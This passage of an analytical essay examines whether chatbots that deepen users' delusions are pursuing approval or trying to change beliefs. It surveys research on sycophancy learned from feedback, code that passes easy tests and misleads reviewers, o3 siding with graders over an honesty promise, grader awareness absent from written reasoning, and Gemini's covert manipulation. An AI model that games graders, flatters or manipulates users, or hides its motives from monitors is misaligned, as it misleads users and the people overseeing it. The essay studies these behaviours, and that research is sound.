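The programming model's reward didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people check programs by writing a few easy tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. It learned to write programs that passed easy tests and failed harder ones. These programs were also more difficult to read, so the students relied even more on their own easy tests. The model had never been rewarded for anyone's false belief, yet its programs were much like what a programmer might write to fool an examiner. When the team rewarded models for being correct,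 the models misled people far less often.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. This kind of detector had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the new programming model. This might be because the model did not represent its programs as flawed, or because the detector relied on the wrong signal.

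### When the chatbot can't tell who wants agreement

Williams and colleagues' chatbots had cues about which users would reward harmful replies. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, asked what happens when a chatbot has much less of this information. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, with simulated users whose emotional reactions served as the reward. Some of these users secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. Such users made up 24.6% of the original set, which came from earlier work, and the team varied their share from 0% to 50%.

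They then tested the chatbot on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, half of them by people whom the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. Before training, the chatbot told 34% of these people that they weren't in the wrong, without mentioning anything they had done badly. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in training raised this rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Training with no such users hardly changed it.

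The chatbot became more likely to side with people whether or not they were at fault, and the gap between the two groups remained. Its threshold for siding with someone had dropped, but it was no worse at telling who was at fault. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that agreement becomes more common when agreeing replies score higher on average. The users' first messages gave only weak clues to what they wanted, so the chatbot learned to agree more with everybody.

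Some people in the test asked the chatbot to tell them if they were in the wrong, but asking gave them no measurable protection. Training increased the chatbot's endorsement of people at fault by 11 points if they had asked for honesty and by 13 points if they had not. Brooks also kept asking whether he sounded delusional, so this test is probably a better model of his case than the therapy chatbot. ChatGPT could have agreed with him because of what other users had rewarded, without identifying him as vulnerable.

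When Zhang and colleagues told the chatbot during training what each user wanted, it learned to target people. After training, it endorsed at least 96% of users who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and was more critical than before of users who were at fault but hadn't asked for validation. The same reward can therefore teach a chatbot to flatter everyone or only some users, depending on what it can find out about them. Memory features may make commercial chatbots more likely to target people, because they provide more information about each user.

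Standard sycophancy tests missed this change as well. The team also tested six usable chatbots that other researchers had trained for empathy. When people at fault asked for honesty, five of the six endorsed them more often than the models they were built from did. This comparison is weaker evidence because the chatbots differed from the original models in several ways at once.

### Clicks from real users

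Companies that train on real clicks have had related problems, although they have published less about manipulation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a public chatbot whose developers trained models to predict thumbs-up clicks but decided that the predictions were too easy to exploit as a direct reward. Users often waited for the final answer before giving a thumbs-up, even when the chatbot had asked a useful clarifying question, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. Thumbs-ups also clustered at the ends of conversations, where flattery and farewells were common. Meta's heart-seeking chatbot had learned to say goodbye for much the same reason. After a failed experiment, the developers kept the predictions as one of several scores for choosing among candidate replies, so users' approval still has some influence.

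Han and colleagues chose hearts as their main signal partly because hearts were associated with users coming back. Among new users of Meta AI, a 10-point higher rate of thumbs-up on the first day was associated with 5% higher odds of still using it in the second week, and the association was stronger for hearts. Users also tended to give hearts to encouraging, positive replies. A company that chooses a signal because it is associated with retention is indirectly training for retention, which could reward the chatbot for strengthening a user's conviction. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) recommends predicting several kinds of user behaviour over different periods, instead of one reaction, so that developers can see which behaviour a chatbot has learned to exploit.

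*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to make a model spread false information to others. Users who sincerely reward flattery might also change what a model tells others, without meaning to.

### What simulated users leave out

Researchers decide how simulated users behave. Williams and colleagues gave theirs preferences that rewarded harmful replies, and they acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic. Real booking systems don't always fail, for example, and skipping vital medication doesn't reliably make people happier with a chatbot. In three of the four settings, the model that rated the chatbot was the same one the chatbot had started from, so the chatbot may partly have learned what a language model rates highly. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their result depends on how strongly the simulated users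 reward validation.

Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. Their 2% result strengthens this reply, because it suggests the behaviour could emerge even if only a small minority of real users rewarded harmful replies. They also point out that, when they wrote, the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. But those platforms may also have attracted more vulnerable people, so the cases don't show that the training caused the behaviour.

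None of these experiments measured whether a real person's delusion grew. In most of the training conversations in Williams and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot also replied only once or twice. The team tried up to ten replies, but training became unstable and produced no more harm. They expect better training methods to make manipulation over long conversations more effective. Their results can't show what a chatbot would learn from users who, like Brooks, come back every day for three weeks.

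## How can one tell whether a model aims to change beliefs?

Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to write what simulated users rewarded, but at least three different processes could have produced their replies. The same is true of ChatGPT's praise of Brooks:

- A reflex of agreement: cues in the conversation, such as a user's excitement about a discovery, make praise more likely. The model represents nothing about how the user will react.
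- Pursuit of approval: the model picks the reply that it expects the user, or whatever grades the model, to rate highest.
- Pursuit of a change in belief: the model picks replies that it expects to alter what the user believes.

A model might aim to change beliefs as an end in itself or as a means to approval. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends the change in both cases. Most of the available evidence concerns approval-seeking, and very little directly addresses whether models aim to change beliefs.

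### When approval and belief come apart

In most conversations, all three processes lead to the same reply, because praise that pleases users also tends to convince them. The table shows some situations where the replies should differ, assuming that a model that aims to change beliefs tries to make users more confident in their theories.

| Situation | Agrees by reflex | Pursues approval | Pursues stronger belief |
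|---|---|---|---|
| The user is already certain | Keeps praising | Keeps praising | Stops arguing for the theory |
| The user likes being challenged | Keeps praising | Challenges the theory | Keeps supporting the theory |
| The user disputes the chatbot's support for the theory | Gives way | Gives way | Argues back |
| Only a grader will read the reply | Keeps praising | Writes what the grader likes | Makes no effort to convince the user |

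Testing a model with a user who likes being challenged could give a misleading result. Training can give a model the habit of criticising whenever someone writes "tear this apart", and it would then appear to be working out what the user likes when it was only responding to a familiar phrase. To rule this out, researchers have to tell the model what the user likes through a cue that training never rewarded it for responding to.

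Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, describes a test in which researchers from UNESCO and University College London disputed climate answers that 15 models had got right. All 15 models gave up a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. Illingworth has noticed something similar with poems. The chatbot praises a poem, Illingworth calls it trash, and the chatbot agrees. A model trying to convince Illingworth of the poem's merits would presumably have defended it. But if a model aimed to strengthen whatever its user already thought, giving way would serve that aim well.

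In Moore and colleagues' logs, a chatbot dismissed a user's evidence that it was not sentient. This fits an aim of changing beliefs better than an aim of winning approval. But the chatbot may only have been staying consistent with its earlier messages, or the user may have hoped to hear that the evidence was wrong.

### Teaching a model what its grader likes

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to give a model new information about its grader without rewarding the model for using it. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader in the experiments was an automated program that scores computer code.

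They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and style guides, about an invented world. In this world, for example, OpenAI's grader prefers one way of writing loops and users prefer another. They then trained a copy of the model under study to predict the text of these documents, so that it absorbed the claims as background knowledge. Another copy trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party liked and not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then did programming tasks, and the team calculated

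gap = (how often the model uses a style when the grader likes it and users don't) − (how often it uses the style when users like it and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

In the team's early attempts, the documents described only one party's taste, and models assumed that other parties shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leaders, learned that EU law favored a certain style and concluded that the leaders must endorse EU law. The team solved this problem by describing two parties with opposing tastes. They then tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leaders. On a set of short programming tasks, the team could correctly identify from the gaps whom each model had learned to please.

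The team then tested versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the job. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing and leaders who preferred honesty, a late version broke its promise 87% of the time. When these preferences were reversed, it broke its promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader generally grew during training, while its choices between other parties changed comparatively little.

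A fixed reflex can't easily explain these gaps, because nobody had rewarded the copies for acting on the documents. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that the documents made the grader sound more important than its rivals, but this wouldn't easily explain why the preference for the grader grew during training. The results are therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue approval, if a program's score counts as approval. They provide little evidence about whether a model aims to change beliefs, since it can learn what a code-scoring program rewards without considering what anybody believes.

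These findings may also not apply to ordinary chat. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might rely on simple habits to satisfy users in conversation, yet reason about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training. In the course project *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after similar training, and did not replicate the effect. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026), who worked on the o3 study, later described today's models as fairly consistently reward-seeking. Olmo and o3 were trained differently, so both could be right about the models they tested, but the Olmo result is a reason not to assume that every model given this kind of training seeks reward.

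### What training is likely to produce

Instead of testing a finished model, researchers can ask which habits and aims training is likely to make more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, do this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that one can identify from the text of a reply, the equation is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here T is the share of replies with the trait, and ΔT is the change in that share over one training step. For each reply, s is 1 if it has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies the reply's probability. Suppose 40% of replies follow a hint in the user's message, and a training step makes each of them 1.2 times as likely. The other replies must become about 0.87 times as likely for the probabilities to sum to one. The covariance of s and ω is 0.4 × 0.6 × (1.2 − 0.87),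 or about 0.08, so the share of replies that follow the hint rises from 40% to 48%.

The equation applies whether or not the reward targets the trait. Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if it spreads only because it tends to accompany rewarded replies. They trained a very small model on multiple-choice sums in which the prompt mentioned somebody's suggested answer, and rewarded it for correct answers, whether or not they matched the suggestion. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. It had learned to rely on suggestions because this often led to the correct answer. No one's approval had affected its reward, though someone who saw only the finished model might think it was eager to please.

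Some research suggests that such narrow habits do less well when training is more varied. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

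For example, a hypothetical chatbot trained only on conversations with amateur mathematicians might earn as much reward by praising every theory as by working out what will score well. If it were trained on a hundred kinds of task, praising theories would help in only one of them, while working out what will score well could help in all of them.

This argument gives less support to the idea that a model aims to change beliefs, because convincing a user brings no reward when a program checks the answer. But an approval-seeking model might still learn to persuade people wherever persuasion won approval, as it could have in the advice conversations that Williams and colleagues simulated. There may also be several versions of each aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour, with blurry boundaries between them. For instance,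 a chatbot might pursue a user's thumbs-up or the reward model's score, and in most conversations nobody could tell which.

### Interrupting a delusional conversation

Højmark and colleagues' method requires retraining the model, whereas anyone can change a prompt. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, used prompts to test why chatbots affirm delusional claims in long conversations. The users were simulated, and the chatbot in most of the experiments was Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's models. Luthra considered six explanations:

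- The model is just being helpful.
- It assumes that the user is an expert.
- Emotional content confuses it.
- It treats humans differently from AI agents.
- It is incapable of criticising the claims.
- It doesn't recognise the role its own messages play.

The model was capable of criticising the claims, and did so correctly when Luthra presented them outside the conversation. Neither describing the user as senior nor removing emotional content had a clear effect. The model pushed back when Luthra told it to be honest, told it that its engagement had made the user more confident, or asked it to assess its own conduct. But it drifted back to affirming the claims within a few turns once the user resumed the original line. The samples were small, and Luthra tested the effects of seniority and emotional content on only one model.

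The pushback is weak evidence against the idea that the model aimed to strengthen the user's belief, because a model with that aim would have had no obvious reason to object on learning that it had succeeded. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model was pursuing approval or acting on reflex. An approval-seeking model might criticise the claims when an instruction called for it and then return to pleasing the user. A model with only reflexes might do the same, responding first to the instruction and then to the user's renewed enthusiasm.

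Luthra's preferred explanation, still untested, is that the model's earlier affirmations outweigh a brief correction. This would fit Mehta and colleagues' finding that delusional messages from chatbots strongly predicted more such messages. Researchers could test the explanation by replacing the chatbot's earlier replies with sober ones and leaving the user's messages unchanged. If the next reply was also sober, the original affirmations were probably part of the cause.

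Long conversations don't always make chatbots worse. The news site 404 Media reported on a study in which the safer models became more cautious as delusional conversations went on. This is consistent with Luthra's explanation, since a chatbot that starts cautiously would build on its own cautious replies. The growing caution might also just be a response to more signs that the user is unwell.

### Agreement when there is nobody to please

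Chatbots might also agree with a delusion because they treat what users tell them as evidence. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) found that safety failures went along with gradual acceptance of the user's premises rather than emotional validation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that when models give in to a user's factual errors, it is often because they give too much weight to information in the prompt, not because they are trying to please anyone.

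Researchers gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. They then added a claim in favour of a wrong answer and varied who made it. The models followed the claim much more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. However, an unsupported claim had slightly more influence when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

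Another of their experiments tests more directly whether models seek approval. They told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both conditions, they said the score depended only on being correct. The user's mistaken belief influenced the answers about equally either way. A model trying to please the user should have agreed less when the user could not see its answer, and one trying to please the grader would have had no reason to follow the user's belief unless it took the belief as evidence.

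This is good evidence that models sometimes agree with a user without seeking approval or trying to convince the user. However, the evidence comes from factual questions with a few fixed answers, and praise for a new theory may work differently.

If agreement is a kind of updating, then suppressing it could make a model less responsive to good evidence. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when a credible source suggested the answer, including on questions where the source was right, the rates were 27% and 98%. Removing a tiny set of internal settings (weights) that supported sycophancy in open models made them less sycophantic, but also less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

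Agreement and praise may also have different causes. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal activity when they agreed with a false claim, agreed with a true one, or praised the user. They found a separate pattern for each and could strengthen or weaken one with little effect on the others. ChatGPT's compliments to Brooks and its endorsement of his mathematics might therefore have come from different processes. The experiment does not show whether either process served an aim, because the patterns only distinguish kinds of reply.

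More relevant internal evidence comes from Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which Højmark and colleagues describe. Researchers found that the model internally distinguished training tasks that were easy to exploit from those that were not. When they interfered with its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell. This supports the idea that the model used that representation to get reward. Evidence that a model aims to change beliefs would need a similar experiment on its representation of its user's beliefs.

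### Written reasoning and the search for motives

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they reply, and reading these thoughts can reveal a great deal about what the models are trying to do. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a user asked o3 for an odd number, but other text showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model explicitly set aside the user's request to satisfy the grader.

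A model can act on what it believes about its grader without mentioning this in its reasoning. In tests of reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy the grader in 39–42%, so at least some of those actions came without any written mention of a grader. In training tasks for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled attempts, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

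A model can also write down a motive that did not produce its reply, as Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot probably did. Luthra notes that researchers can test a stated reason by rewriting or resampling parts of the reasoning and seeing whether the outcome changes. GPT-4o did not write out its reasoning before replying to Brooks, so his transcript lacks even this imperfect evidence.

Behaviour alone can be just as misleading. Meinke distinguishes reward-hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by unintended means, from reward-seeking, in which it reasons about how to get one. An AI-controlled boat in a racing game learned to spin in circles because this scored points. It was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of reward. Meinke also describes a model that is reward-seeking without reward-hacking. It could cheat on a programming test but behaves well because it expects the grader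 to catch it.

Tests for reward-seeking have the same weakness. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model seemed loyal to users because it chose what they wanted over what the grader seemed to want, but it then explained that graders would reward this choice. Partly for this reason, the team preferred to change models' background knowledge rather than describe the grader's preferences in the prompt, where a capable model might recognise a test.

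There may also be no single motive behind everything a chatbot writes. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing models by the computations that influence their behavior, each of which may be active only in certain contexts. On this view, ChatGPT could have praised Brooks by reflex on most days and done something closer to planning when it wrote its long rebuttal of his brother.

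### A test that could separate the three

Researchers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method to test whether a model aims to change beliefs in ordinary conversation. They would invent a society of amateur mathematicians and write thousands of documents about what its members like and what makes them surer of their theories. Praise normally pleases people and makes them surer, but members of this society might reward praise with a thumbs-up without taking it seriously, and become surer of a theory only when it seems to survive harsh criticism.

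Four copies of the chatbot would each learn a different combination of these facts, then reply to members with flawed theories. The table uses invented figures to show how often each copy might praise a theory.

| What the copy has learned | Agrees by reflex | Pursues approval | Pursues stronger belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise wins approval and strengthens belief | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Praise wins approval, criticism strengthens belief | 80% | 80% | 20% |
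| Criticism wins approval, praise strengthens belief | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Criticism wins approval and strengthens belief | 80% | 20% | 20% |

Real models would probably fall somewhere between these columns, so it would help to calculate two effects. The effect of approval is the average rate of praise when praise wins approval, minus the average rate when criticism does. It would be 60 percentage points for a model that pursued only approval and zero for the other two. The effect of belief is the average rate of praise when praise strengthens belief, minus the average rate when criticism does. It would be 60 points only for the model that pursued stronger belief. A chatbot that tried to talk people out of flawed theories would also aim to change beliefs, but its effect of belief would be negative.

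A model that agrees by reflex should show neither effect, but the same would be true of a model that had failed to absorb the documents. Højmark and colleagues found that models rarely recalled the new facts in some tasks. The researchers should therefore also instruct each copy to win members' approval, and separately to convince them. If a copy used the facts when instructed but ignored them in ordinary conversation, finding no effect would be much better evidence of a reflex. The researchers could also test the method on models trained for a known purpose, such as raising simulated users' confidence in their theories.

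Another difficulty is that a helpful chatbot might learn that members reward criticism, conclude that they want it, and provide it for their sake rather than to win approval. The documents could separate these motives by describing members who ask for one thing but reward another with their clicks. A chatbot that followed the clicks against the members' stated wishes would be pursuing approval. The researchers should count praise and agreement separately, and repeat the test after a long flattering conversation in case the chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones.

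If the chatbot did try to strengthen beliefs, a further experiment could test whether it did so to gain approval. Some copies would learn that convinced members return and give high ratings, and others that convinced members leave and never rate anything again. If only the first group tried to convince members, the chatbot was probably pursuing approval. If both groups tried equally hard, approval would be a less likely explanation.

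The test would not require deluding a real person, because simulated users could play the members. But researchers outside OpenAI could run it on the version of GPT-4o that Brooks used only if the company let them retrain copies of that version. If they had copies from before and after OpenAI trained the model on users' clicks, they could also find out whether that training had made the model aim to change beliefs.

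## What do these cases show about the threat from misaligned AI?

Nobody has run such a test on the model Brooks used, so anyone assessing the threat from AI has to decide how much his case should count without knowing what goal, if any, ChatGPT was pursuing. An AI system is misaligned if it behaves in ways its developers did not intend, and by that standard a chatbot that deepens delusions is already misaligned. But the scenarios that worry researchers most involve scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides this from the people who oversee it. A scheming model might persuade an engineer to give it more access to a company's computers, or convince regulators that it is safe. Delusional spirals can look like an early form of scheming because they also involve an AI system leading people into false beliefs.

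### Four questions about a model's influence

The comparison with scheming runs together four questions:

- Capability: can the model change what people believe or do?
- Propensity: how often does it use manipulative techniques?
- Goal: would it use its influence to pursue a goal of its own?
- Harm: how much damage does its influence do, with or without a goal?

A chatbot that is skilled at persuasion might never manipulate anyone unless somebody tells it to, while one that has no goals and flatters users clumsily might still hurt thousands of people.

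Delusional spirals mainly provide evidence about harm. Researchers are still uncertain how much of the harm comes from the chatbot and how many people it affects, but they could answer both questions without identifying the model's aim.

Spirals are weaker evidence of persuasive ability than they may seem. Brooks's beliefs changed dramatically in under three weeks, but ChatGPT was pushing him towards something he would have liked to be true. A scheming model would often have to convince people of things they had reason to doubt. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can also lead thousands of them into delusions while failing to convince nearly everyone else. That success rate would be of little use to a schemer that needed to persuade one particular engineer, but more useful to one that could work through any willing user, for example by getting them to run a program.

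The transcripts also show a strong tendency to flatter, at least in the conversations that people chose to donate. They provide the weakest evidence about the chatbots' goals, because a chatbot that agreed automatically, without pursuing any goal, would have produced much the same transcripts.

### A small update and a large one

An example with invented numbers shows how little the spirals should change our minds about goals. Suppose a chatbot is either a goal-directed manipulator, which tries to change users' beliefs for some purpose of its own, or has only a reflex of winning approval by agreeing. Before seeing any evidence, we give the manipulator a probability of 2%. We then learn that the chatbot has drawn some of its users into delusional spirals. We would have expected this with probability 0.8 from a manipulator and 0.7 from a reflex. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the chatbot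 is a manipulator becomes

(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.7) = 0.016 / 0.702 ≈ 2.3%

However disturbing the spirals are, they barely change the probability, because we expected them almost as much from a reflex.

Now suppose that we had instead seen the chatbot keep up its influence at the cost of approval. A user gets tired of a theory, says so and clicks thumbs-down, but the chatbot keeps steering the conversation back to it. A manipulator might do this with probability 0.3, since it would often give up or try something subtler, and a reflex with probability 0.02. Starting again from 2%, the probability becomes

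(0.02 × 0.3) / (0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.02) = 0.006 / 0.0256 ≈ 23%

Neither kind of chatbot is likely to persist like this, but a manipulator is 15 times as likely to do so as the other kind. For spirals, the ratio was only 1.14. If we looked for such persistence and did not find it, the probability that the chatbot is a manipulator would fall to 1.4%. This is only mildly reassuring, because most manipulators in the example would not have persisted either.

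The 23% depends heavily on the guess of 0.02. Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot tends to go on endorsing a delusion once it has started, and the same habit might make it keep returning to a theory that its user has abandoned. If the probability that a reflex would produce this persistence were 0.1 instead, the probability that the chatbot is a manipulator would rise only to about 6%.

It would therefore help to look for influence that can't be a continuation of earlier messages. A chatbot with a goal of its own might push many unconnected users towards the same belief, whereas a sycophantic one follows each user's own inclinations. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 18 of Moore and colleagues' 19 logs, which is the closest the logs come to showing a common direction. Such claims could help a model whose goal was to gain sympathy or protection. But people drawn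 to the idea of sentient chatbots may have been more likely to end up in the study, and stories about sentient machines are common in training text.

Counting every new transcript as further evidence of a manipulator would also be a mistake. The evidence in the example was a single fact about the chatbot, that it draws some users into spirals. Thirty transcripts that people collected *because* they contained spirals would only confirm that fact. If we instead applied the ratio of 0.8 to 0.7 once for each transcript, the probability of a manipulator would reach 53%.

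### An experiment that supplied the goal

Experiments can measure capability and propensity more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between two fictional investment funds or a choice between two fictional health supplements. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, then either talked to Gemini for at least five turns or read information cards. Afterwards they rated their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

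The team randomly divided participants into three groups of similar size. In the two groups that talked to Gemini, it had a covert goal of winning the participant over to one side. Under explicit steering, the team also instructed it to use particular manipulative techniques. Under non-explicit steering, the team did not mention these techniques and instructed it not to deceive participants or make up misinformation. The cards also favoured one side, so the experiment measured how much more effective a conversation was than one-sided reading.

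The table gives odds ratios relative to the cards, so a figure above 1 means the outcome was more common after talking to Gemini. A belief counted as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale, and as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to Gemini's side.

| Outcome | Steering | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Explicit | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 |
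| Strengthened belief | Non-explicit | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Flipped belief | Explicit | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Flipped belief | Non-explicit | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79 |
| Agreed to a further step, such as a petition | Explicit | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Agreed to a further step, such as a petition | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Committed money | Explicit | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Committed money | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.02 |

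The largest effect was in finance, where 49% of eligible participants strengthened their belief under explicit steering, compared with 17% of those who read the cards. Effects on behaviour were smaller. In finance, 62% of participants under explicit steering put some of their bonus into the investment, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. Gemini was least persuasive in health, where only two of the eight differences were statistically significant, and one of those favoured the cards.

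Part of the gap between domains comes from the cards. The health cards took the form of reviews by other users, and 58% of eligible participants strengthened their belief after reading them, so Gemini had much less room to do better. Results also differed by country, particularly between India and the other two. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a test in one domain or country may not predict results in another.

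Their other main finding is that propensity does not reliably predict efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or behaviour change. Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and casting doubt on other sources of information. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet none of the four outcomes in the policy domain differed significantly between these groups. Participants were less likely to come round to Gemini's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it cast doubt on other sources or maligned a group of people. These are only correlations. Gemini may, for instance, have appealed to fear or guilt when a participant was already resisting.

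The counts are also uncertain. The judging model did well on clear examples but matched human judgements only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. More importantly for delusional spirals, the eight techniques don't include flattery, so most of ChatGPT's praise for Brooks would not have counted as manipulation, although its rebuttal of his brother might have counted as casting doubt on the people around him.

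Because the experimenters gave Gemini its goal, the study can't show whether a model would try to change beliefs for a goal of its own. In a supplementary test with simulated participants, 1.9% of Gemini's replies contained one of the techniques when its instructions were just to help the participant decide, compared with 22.3% under non-explicit steering and 64.5% under explicit steering. Most of its manipulative behaviour therefore seems to have come from being given a side to argue for, whereas, as far as anyone knows, nobody gave ChatGPT a side to argue for with Brooks.

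Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as deliberately getting around a person's capacity to reason, but they measured techniques and outcomes, which would look the same whether or not the model acted deliberately. They did not test weeks of daily use or conversations about mental health or companionship, which they suggest for future work.

### Where safety frameworks put manipulation

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that describe the severe risks they look for and how they will respond. Most treat manipulation as something people do *with* a model. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as a kind of misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. A model reaches Google's threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in ways reasonably expected to cause severe harm. Google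 calls this threshold exploratory. Google DeepMind (2026) also presents it as a way to track capabilities that people could misuse.

Google deals with misalignment in another part of the framework. A model reaches the first threshold there when it has enough stealth and awareness of its own situation that Google can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. A chatbot that flatters its users into delusions fits neither part very well, because nobody is misusing it and it isn't evading anyone's control.

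The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which experts from many countries wrote to inform governments, makes a similar division. It puts influence and manipulation under malicious use, loss of control under malfunctions, and threats to human autonomy under systemic risks. A delusional spiral is arguably a malfunction that has manipulative effects and could become a systemic risk. It therefore overlaps with all three categories, but it doesn't involve the malicious user that the chapter on manipulation is meant to cover.

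OpenAI has changed how it handles manipulation more than Google has. An early version of its Preparedness Framework included persuasion, and the highest threshold, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. It also lists five areas for further research, including models that undermine their safeguards or deliberately do badly in tests, but persuasion is in neither group. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company will instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

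That was on 15 April 2025, nine days before OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as an issue for society and regulators. thezvi objected that the need for a response from society doesn't excuse OpenAI from responding too. But keeping the old category might not have prevented the GPT-4o failure, because a model can be very good at encouraging people who are already partly convinced even if it is far from able to convince almost anyone of anything.

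OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document defines harmful manipulation as risks from the "strategic distortion of human behavior", and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Deception by models falls under a separate category, loss of control. OpenAI has set no risk levels for manipulation, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This argument is only partly convincing for delusional spirals, since a simple test for sycophancy might have stopped the April update.

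The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that accompanies the AI Act, may be a better fit. Akbulut and colleagues read the code as defining harmful manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes. On that reading, a chatbot with no goal and no malicious user could qualify. OpenAI wrote a category to comply with the code, and the word "strategic" in it suggests a narrower reading that requires someone to have a strategy.

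Severity is another obstacle. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Spirals could conceivably reach this scale. OpenAI estimates that roughly 490,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Nobody knows what share of them ChatGPT gravely injures, but even 1% would be 4,900 people. But OpenAI also requires that the harm be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy, and spirals develop over weeks and can sometimes be reversed. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the harm must come from a single incident, so 51 deaths after 51 unrelated conversations might not count.

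In a related argument, Google cites the slower pace of manipulation and society's ability to defend itself as reasons not to require more expensive security for such models. Slower harm leaves more time to respond, but only if somebody notices it.

### Does the word exaggerate the threat or hide it?

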